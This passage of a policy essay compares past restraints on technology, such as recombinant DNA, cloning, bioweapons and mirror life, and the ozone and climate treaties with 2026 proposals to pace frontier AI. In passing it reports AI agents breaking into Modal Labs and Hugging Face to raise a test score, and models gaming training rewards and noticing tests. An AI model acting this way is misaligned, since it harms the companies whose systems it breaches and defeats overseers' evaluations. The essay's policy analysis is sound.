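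Governments can also reverse such restraints. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025, and President Trump ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the same month. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, object that supporters justify the US reform partly by citing a supposed AI arms race, and that it may expose the public to more radiation.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

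In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other biologists published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or new resistance to antibiotics, might escape the laboratory. Scientists who complied gave up a chance to be first in an exciting field. According to a passage quoted in *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress*, everyone observed the moratorium.

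The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments was short. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and officials met for three days at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions that depended on the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, made these precautions binding conditions of its grants. It relaxed most of them over the next few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by modified bacteria. Researchers are known to have broken the later rules at least once. In 1977 a team in San Francisco racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the funder had certified it, and said they then destroyed the results.

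Berg's letter asked people to wait for safety rules rather than abandon the field, so it is a precedent for slowing AI development but not for banning it. It was also easier to obey because few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of those depended on public grants.

### Cloned and edited babies

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. When they announced the birth in 1997, President Clinton quickly barred federal money for cloning humans. Britain and many other countries made cloning humans a crime, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005. A company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby but never offered proof.

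The incentive to clone people is weak. Most infertile couples have other options, and Barnett and colleagues are right that a state that wanted cloned geniuses would wait decades for them. Cloning also works poorly in animals close to humans. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy infants. A doctor who tried this with people would have to expect many miscarriages. But companies sell cloned dogs for about $50,000, so there is probably some demand for cloned children that laws and medical ethics have kept anyone from meeting.

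Germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants inherit, could prevent some inherited diseases, although doctors can usually prevent them by screening embryos. Such editing became much easier after 2012, when scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed any edits that would pass to descendants, as UN News (2015) reported. Three years later, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court jailed him for three years. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

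Nobody else has announced an edited baby, so the norm survived He Jiankui's breach. But the world learned of the breach because he wanted recognition, and someone who kept quiet might have escaped notice for years. The commercial incentive is also growing. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear bombs. They also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Biological weapons were easier to give up than most weapons that rival countries have held. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972 and in force from 1975,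 banned developing and stockpiling them but did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. From 1973 it expanded its weapons programme under cover of a civilian organization, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

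Many Soviet officials wrongly assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections the United States had no good way to prove otherwise. Countries later negotiated an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. American restraint has lasted more than fifty years. No government openly has a biological weapons programme today, but given the Soviet record, this doesn't prove that none has a secret one.

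### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but a laboratory might eventually build one. Immune systems might fail to recognize it, and the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria might not attack it.

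In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists from nine countries argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling new evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reported that the scientists asked funders to refuse such work but allow research on mirror molecules. Some of the signatories gave up their own ambitions, including Kate Adamala, who had worked towards mirror cells before she changed her mind, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

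Forgoing mirror bacteria meant giving up little of practical value. Their main proposed use is making mirror molecules for drugs, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) points out that chemists could probably make enough of these without the bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage when experts raised the alarm.

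Institutions responded quickly. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended that countries agree on red lines. On 20 July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but as of October no binding worldwide ban existed, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

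When writing *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, Ireland (2026) knew of no group trying to build a mirror organism, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects with that aim, some as recently as 2019. Researchers disagree about where to stop. Some want to ban mirror ribosomes, which would make a mirror cell's proteins, but the techniques that lead towards mirror life also produce useful drugs. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that agreed stopping points would not bind anyone who wanted to cause a catastrophe.

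*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that the United States commit to not building mirror life even if it suspects a rival of doing so. This makes sense because an American mirror bacterium would not protect against a foreign one and would itself endanger Americans. The report also calls for action before anyone creates mirror life, since containment may be impossible afterwards.

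So far, mirror life is better evidence that scientists can object early than that restraint will last. The warning is two years old, and experts think a mirror organism is probably ten to thirty years away, so nobody has yet been able to make one and chosen not to. The Straits Times article cites a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei argued that a sufficiently powerful AI model could greatly speed up the work of creating one.

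### The conditions that recur

Five conditions appear repeatedly in these cases, though hardly any case has all of them. The judgements in the table are rough.

| | Dreaded harm | Few capable actors | Weak incentive | Strong professional norm | Breach easy to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Human cloning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Germline editing | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
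| Biological weapons | Yes | No | For nuclear powers | Partly | No |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Mirror life | Yes | So far | Yes | Yes | No |

People dreaded the harm in every case, but many also dreaded the hydrogen bomb, which was built anyway, so dread isn't enough to restrain a technology. Some countries restrained nuclear power despite a real incentive to use it and no general professional taboo against it. Being able to act alone helped. Germany's decision was expensive and led to deaths, but France's reactors gave France no power over Germany.

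AI only partly meets the condition of dread. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) reported that a UN panel of 40 scientists concluded in July 2026 that nobody can currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. But the public turned against nuclear power after accidents it could see, and Korzekwa notes that opponents still cite them decades later. The break-in at Hugging Face did far less damage. People also use AI every day without coming to harm, which makes the danger harder to imagine. An accident might make it easier to imagine, but the public's response wouldn't necessarily be useful. Much of the public concluded from Chernobyl that there should be no reactors, although the accident was a good argument for making them safer.

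Only a handful of companies can train the best AI models, and they all depend on the same few chip suppliers, so the number of capable actors still seems to favour restraint of frontier AI. The incentives to build it, however, are far from weak. Maas observes that some restrained technologies needed long development with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell along the way. A mirror bacterium would earn nothing until it was finished, and perhaps nothing afterwards, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they build the next.

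AI's professional norms are also weaker than those of biology in 1974. Berg's group included leaders of the field, and public funders could enforce its recommendations. AI companies pay for their own research, and Korzekwa doubts that a taboo can work in a field where so many people have already built careers. The employees' letter of July 2026 is a sign that a norm in favour of pacing may be forming.

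Violations of a ban on dangerous AI would be harder to detect than a nuclear power station, because a data centre can train a dangerous model without looking unusual. IFP, a Washington think tank, has recommended that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying rules on AI. A single violation could also do more harm. Two reactors are about twice as dangerous as one, and He Jiankui's experiment directly affected only a few children, but one uncontrolled superintelligence might cause a global disaster. A ban that worked as well as the one on edited babies could therefore still fail to prevent such a disaster.

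### How far the cases carry over

AI Impacts looked for cases of restraint, partly by brainstorming and asking for suggestions, so its three studies can't show how often people resist a tempting technology. But one good case is enough to refute the claim that nobody ever does. Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors is probably the best candidate, because the reactors worked and economists have estimated the cost of closing them.

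A more damaging objection is that the rewards people gave up were smaller than those AI offers. In 2023 Korzekwa thought the comparison was reasonably good, since AI companies were attracting about $100 billion a year and the benefits of geoengineering might run into trillions. That reply is weaker now, because four companies alone planned to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The benefits of geoengineering would also go to the whole world, whereas AI companies expect to keep much of what they earn. Korzekwa himself expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power.

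Many of these pauses were only delays. A seven-month pause in certain DNA experiments offers little reassurance to someone who wants AI never to surpass people. But people who want pacing are asking for a delay, and the biologists used theirs to write safety rules. Heninger, who thinks regulation could stop AI progress for a long time, says that most of the historical evidence is for pauses of about fifty years, which makes it much weaker evidence about a pause of a thousand years.

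Restraining some technologies did harm. Thousands of people may die each year from air pollution that nuclear power would have prevented, and earlier vaccines would have saved many lives. Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science* cites a study finding that challenge trials are largely safe. Korzekwa accepts the point about nuclear power and calls public support for America's safety regime "gravely mistaken". A regulator that is blamed for accidents but never for delays could block a harmless medical AI as readily as a dangerous one. The rules on mirror life are a better model because they restrict the organism without restricting the useful molecules. An AI equivalent would restrict training more powerful models but let people keep using the present ones.

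Some opponents of a long pause on AI think it would require a worldwide police state, because research would move to whichever country allowed it. Heninger replies that preventing an innovation is easier than preventing its spread. Most advances in an industry come from a few cities with unusual concentrations of talent and money, and if regulation ruins one of those places, the work doesn't simply move abroad. Copying is much easier, because the copier has a working design and knows the effort will be worthwhile. The United States nearly stopped building nuclear reactors for decades without a police state. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but Heninger says theirs were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

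AI fits the second half of Heninger's argument better than the first. Anyone can copy a finished model, so preventing its spread would be very hard. But China already has a strong AI industry, so if American companies stopped, Chinese developers would have far more to build on than a country starting from nothing. His argument therefore works best for a limit that covers both countries and takes effect before anyone has built the dangerous system. Such a limit would have to bind only a few companies, whereas a limit imposed after a developer had put the model online would have to bind everyone who had downloaded it.

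## What ozone and climate treaties suggest for slowing AI

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs. Every country has since joined, and together they have stopped making nearly all the substances it controls. In a 2022 assessment, scientists expected the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Almost every country has also joined the climate treaties, yet the world emits far more carbon dioxide than in 1992, when governments signed the first one.

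### Why producers accepted limits on CFCs

A small group of chemical companies made the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter of them. DuPont fought regulation for more than a decade but backed an international limit in 1986. In early March 1988 its chief executive refused a request from three senators to stop production. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere too, DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs.

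The evidence had improved after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. But DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It expected new American rules whatever other countries did, and a treaty would put its European competitors under similar limits. It was also better placed than most of them to develop substitutes, which it could sell at higher prices. Historians disagree about how much each reason mattered.

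CFC substitutes were not ready when governments signed the ozone treaty. DuPont had cut back its search for them in the early 1980s because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody had to buy them. The prospect of limits gave companies a reason to resume the work. Electronics firms, which had used a CFC to clean circuit boards, often found they could change their methods so the boards needed no cleaning.

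The United States also stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the treaty would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits worth about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Forecasts that run for nearly 180 years are unreliable, but either estimate could be fifty times too high and the benefits would still exceed the cost.

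### How trade limits changed the incentive to join

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept making CFCs and attracted factories from the countries that joined. The treaty therefore banned members from trading CFCs with non-members, and later from importing many products that contained them. Scott Barrett, the economist who later ran the threshold experiments with Astrid Dannenberg, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits changed countries' incentives.

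Suppose a country has 100 trading partners and trade with each is worth 0.2 to it. Joining the treaty costs it 10 more than it gains from its own cuts. Without trade limits, it does better outside however many others join. Now suppose that members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If *k* of its partners have joined, the country gets 0.2*k* − 10 by joining and 0.2(100 − *k*) by staying out, so joining is better when

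*k* > 75

The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, with a tipping point at 75 partners. If the members also pay 8 of the joining cost, the tipping point falls to 55.

The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so no country had to give up CFCs when only a few small countries had joined. China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply.

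Barrett stressed that the threat to restrict trade was credible because carrying it out served the members' own interests. If they had kept buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, production would have moved there and undone their cuts. Cheating was also hard to hide for long. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned CFC in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the extra gas to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

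### Kyoto, Paris and cheap solar panels

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had much weaker incentives. It required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, and it set no limits for developing countries. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but could escape this penalty by refusing a target for that period. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Most of the remaining countries complied, partly because the collapse of Soviet-era industry had cut emissions in eastern Europe before the treaty was signed.

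Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target. The treaty describes its compliance committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Nearly every country joined, as Barrett's theory would predict for a treaty that requires roughly what its members had already decided to do. The second American withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

Trade limits like the Montreal Protocol's would be much harder to use against carbon, because nearly every product takes energy to make. The European Union has started with a few products, such as steel and cement. Since January 2026, importers have owed a charge for the carbon emitted in making them, less any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign government can therefore collect that money itself by pricing carbon.

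Emissions from fossil fuels reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project, a network of scientists. They grew by almost 2% a year in the decade before the Paris Agreement and by less than 1% a year in the decade after it. Over much the same period, clean energy became much cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that electricity from new large solar farms cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010. The research firm BloombergNEF put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, more than 90% below the 2010 price.

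Cheaper alternatives to fossil fuels have probably done more to limit emissions than treaty obligations have, although nobody can know what would have happened without the Paris Agreement. Households in Pakistan have bought huge numbers of solar panels because the panels save them money. But governments did a lot to make panels cheap. Germany paid generous prices for solar power from 2000, which gave Chinese factories a market, and the price of panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time cumulative global production has doubled. The treaties helped to justify such subsidies. A country that makes solar panels cheaper also helps other countries cut their emissions, whereas if it cuts its own oil use, others partly offset the cut by using more.

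### What could replace more capable AI

People who bought refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas the machine used. Some AI customers likewise want a particular result and don't care what kind of system produces it. A hospital that wants to miss fewer tumours can use a narrow system trained only on scans. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that transformed part of biology, was built only to predict the shapes of proteins. Narrow systems are good substitutes for general ones when a task is well defined and there are plenty of examples to learn from, but they are poor substitutes for an agent that a company can assign to whatever work comes up next. That flexibility is much of what frontier AI companies are selling.

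Slower improvement could replace rapid improvement for more customers, who would still get better AI models but wait longer for them. The chemical industry used a similar stopgap, HCFCs, which damage ozone less than CFCs do and which treaty members agreed to phase out later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post about Anthropic's decision to delay its next model, points out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and two more models in November. The blogger takes this as a sign that Anthropic gave up little by delaying. The releases also mean that a company can postpone a training run without taking anything away from its present customers.

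Neither substitute would satisfy a government that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. A refrigerator that uses a safer gas keeps food just as cold, but an army with last year's AI model may be at a disadvantage against one with this year's. Military users can accept slower improvement only if their rivals slow down too, so an AI agreement would depend even more on participation than the ozone treaty did.

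### Who has agreed to what

The 2026 proposals followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its agents had broken into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face to get a better score on a test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman said the break-ins had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that the world might need time to "harden" against new capabilities.

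The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out a week later, and Amodei and Pachocki signed it (Willison, 2026). It requested tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Senior people were more likely to sign, and Elon Musk's company, xAI, was notably absent.

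In his September essay, Amodei called for a slowdown. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits with their governments' help, and that the United States seek an understanding with China. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Musk and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call.

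President Trump was sceptical of slowing down. On 29 September he and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he had just ordered officials to use for all AI. At the signing, he predicted that the contest would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text at length. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to oversee the whole process, but none of these promises limits how fast they can develop AI.

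Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text allows that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended without signing.

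On 30 November Amodei published an outline for a federal law, and within hours Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The table compares what each proposal or promise would require.

| | Whom it binds | Who checks | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Every country | Scientists can measure the gases in the air | Loss of trade and funding |
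| *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Nobody | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord | Six companies, morally | Auditors the companies bring in | None |
| Anthropic's own promises | Anthropic | Evaluators it admits | None beyond its reputation |
| Amodei's proposed law | All frontier developers in the United States, if Congress passes it | Government agencies, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block a model |
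| OpenAI's proposed limits | Companies that adopt them | Not specified | Not specified |

Only Amodei's proposed law has mechanisms resembling a treaty's, and it doesn't exist yet. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes its five parts. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally. Outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access. A waiting period would slow self-improvement. Finally, the law would either cap the computing power companies use to make models more capable or, as Amodei prefers, bar them from exceeding set capability levels without adequate safeguards.

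The proposed waiting period is the easiest part to put numbers on. Anthropic has promised that for 14 days after training a frontier model, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Suppose each new generation takes *T* days to build and the wait adds *w* days. The rate of progress then falls by

*w*/(*T* + *w*)

If a generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait slows progress by 7% and a 90-day wait by 33%. If AI cuts the time to 60 days, the same waits slow progress by 19% and 60%. The same wait therefore slows progress by a larger percentage as self-improvement speeds up, which fits Amodei's comparison with the control rods in a nuclear reactor. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

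### The argument over a yardstick

The Montreal Protocol gave each gas a number for how much ozone it destroys compared with a standard CFC, so governments could add up different gases under a single limit. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in text it has not seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

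OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. On its own test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

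Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he objected that loss measures only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage when it practises tasks and learns from its scores.

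OpenAI's own models illustrate the problem. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* includes Kaplan's comparison of the models' loss with their scores on a capability index.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to raise its score in ways its makers didn't intend. In Anthropic's tests, models with more pretraining behaved slightly better, although Kaplan cautions that they were also better at noticing they were being tested.

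Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside the first stage, and that figures are hard to compare because companies use different data. He proposed using it alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's example counts only against a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan would combine a capability index with direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

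A limit on computing power would have problems too. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so a rule based on that threshold could miss some of the most capable models.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not show what level is safe. If companies agree to stop at 0.70 but nobody knows whether 0.70 is safe, each will be tempted to argue that 0.69 is just as good.

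### Checking, punishing and paying

Outsiders can't easily confirm that Anthropic has delayed its next model. The company says it moved the start of training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Tech Trenches blogger objects that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the new one, but still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. That risk may be the strongest check on these promises so far.

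Amodei's answer to this problem is embedded evaluators. Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in Asia and the Pacific, accepts that waiting periods would need some method of verification and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, according to Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026). But bank supervisors answer to the government, and the bank can't remove them. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, AI companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A Chinese company would presumably be even less willing to show its secrets to American evaluators.

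OpenAI's proposal leaves enforcement open. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that the company paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies followed similar standards. That is a good argument for shared rules with penalties, but they don't say who would impose the penalties. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* notes that Pachocki's earlier version of the proposal also left open who would verify the milestone.

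Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly may also break competition law. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. AI companies would be holding back a technology that may cause harm rather than one that reduces it, but American courts don't generally excuse such an agreement just because the companies believe it serves the public.

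In a September 2026 statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing AI development. State lawmakers can't remove the risk companies would face under federal law, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Each company could avoid the problem by adopting a limit on its own, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea. It would be safer for Congress to set the limit. Chemical companies didn't face this risk over CFCs once governments had written the limits into law.

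China is the hardest country to bring into an agreement, and American policy gives it little reason to join. The closest equivalent of Montreal's trade limits would be a ban on selling advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, but China can't end the restrictions by slowing down, so they don't work as an incentive. Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", which would leave that problem unsolved. He also praises the hotline for AI incidents that the White House and China agreed to in September 2026, which may prevent a misunderstanding but doesn't require either country to slow down.

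The United States may be able to slow down somewhat without China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if their developers couldn't follow the American lead. American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which should put them about 13 months ahead. Chinese companies close roughly half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have nothing newer to copy for about as long, so the gap might hardly change.

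These estimates rest on little evidence, and limiting American computing power would shrink the country's lead more than delaying releases would. Delaying releases also doesn't slow development inside the companies, which poses some of the danger. Still, if the estimates are roughly right, the United States' position on AI is closer to its position on CFCs in 1987 than most people assume, because it could gain from acting before other countries agree to.

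None of Amodei's five principles includes payments to anyone who would lose from a slowdown. The ozone fund was cheap because CFCs were a small industry. A comparable offer on AI might give countries that accept limits access to the best existing models, or to chips for running them. This would cost American companies less than paying cash, and countries that stayed outside the agreement would miss out on that access.

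### Capture, weakness and American dominance

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors. UA.News reports that critics raised more complaints in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the draft, including its treatment of state laws. Safety rules can favour large companies. A $10 million audit would take half the revenue of a company with $20 million in revenue, but only 0.1% for one with $10 billion.

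But a company seeking protection would probably also want federal rules to override stricter state ones and shield it from lawsuits. In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. DuPont expected to sell substitutes for CFCs, and the limits it supported still protected the ozone layer, which is a reason not to dismiss a rule because its supporters may profit. Congress could reduce the danger of regulatory capture by applying the rules only to the most capable models, so small companies would not have to pay for audits.

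Scepticism about the companies' sincerity is harder to answer. When Anthropic called for a pause in June 2026, shortly after filing privately to sell shares, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said Musk would never slow down. Musk has since endorsed pacing and signed the White House Accord, but neither required him to slow down. Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody yet knows what pacing means in practice, which makes it easy to support.

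Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's plan is too weak to stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have instead proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A ban would be clearer than a 90-day wait, and it would not let companies reach the same dangerous point a few years later. But officials would need a way to recognize superintelligence before anyone built it, and an American ban would not bind China.

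The first version of the Montreal Protocol was also too weak to save the ozone layer, since it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs. Members agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. They could do this because they met regularly, reviewed new science and could tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. Amodei's proposed regulator could likewise lengthen the waiting period. The protocol's history is a good argument for starting with a modest rule, but ozone loss was gradual enough to allow five years of revision. If AI can soon improve itself without human help, the first version of a rule may have to be nearly strong enough.

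Some Chinese commentators call pacing a way to preserve American dominance. Amodei's September essay gives them some support, since he promises extra time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A freeze on capabilities benefits whoever is ahead. Developing countries made a similar complaint about CFC limits, because rich countries had used the gases for decades and their companies would now sell the substitutes. Money and ten extra years to phase them out largely resolved that complaint. For China, the equivalent might be an American promise to relax some chip controls in return for inspections. This would be riskier than the ozone fund, because safer refrigerants gave countries no military advantage, whereas China could keep chips with military uses if the agreement collapsed.
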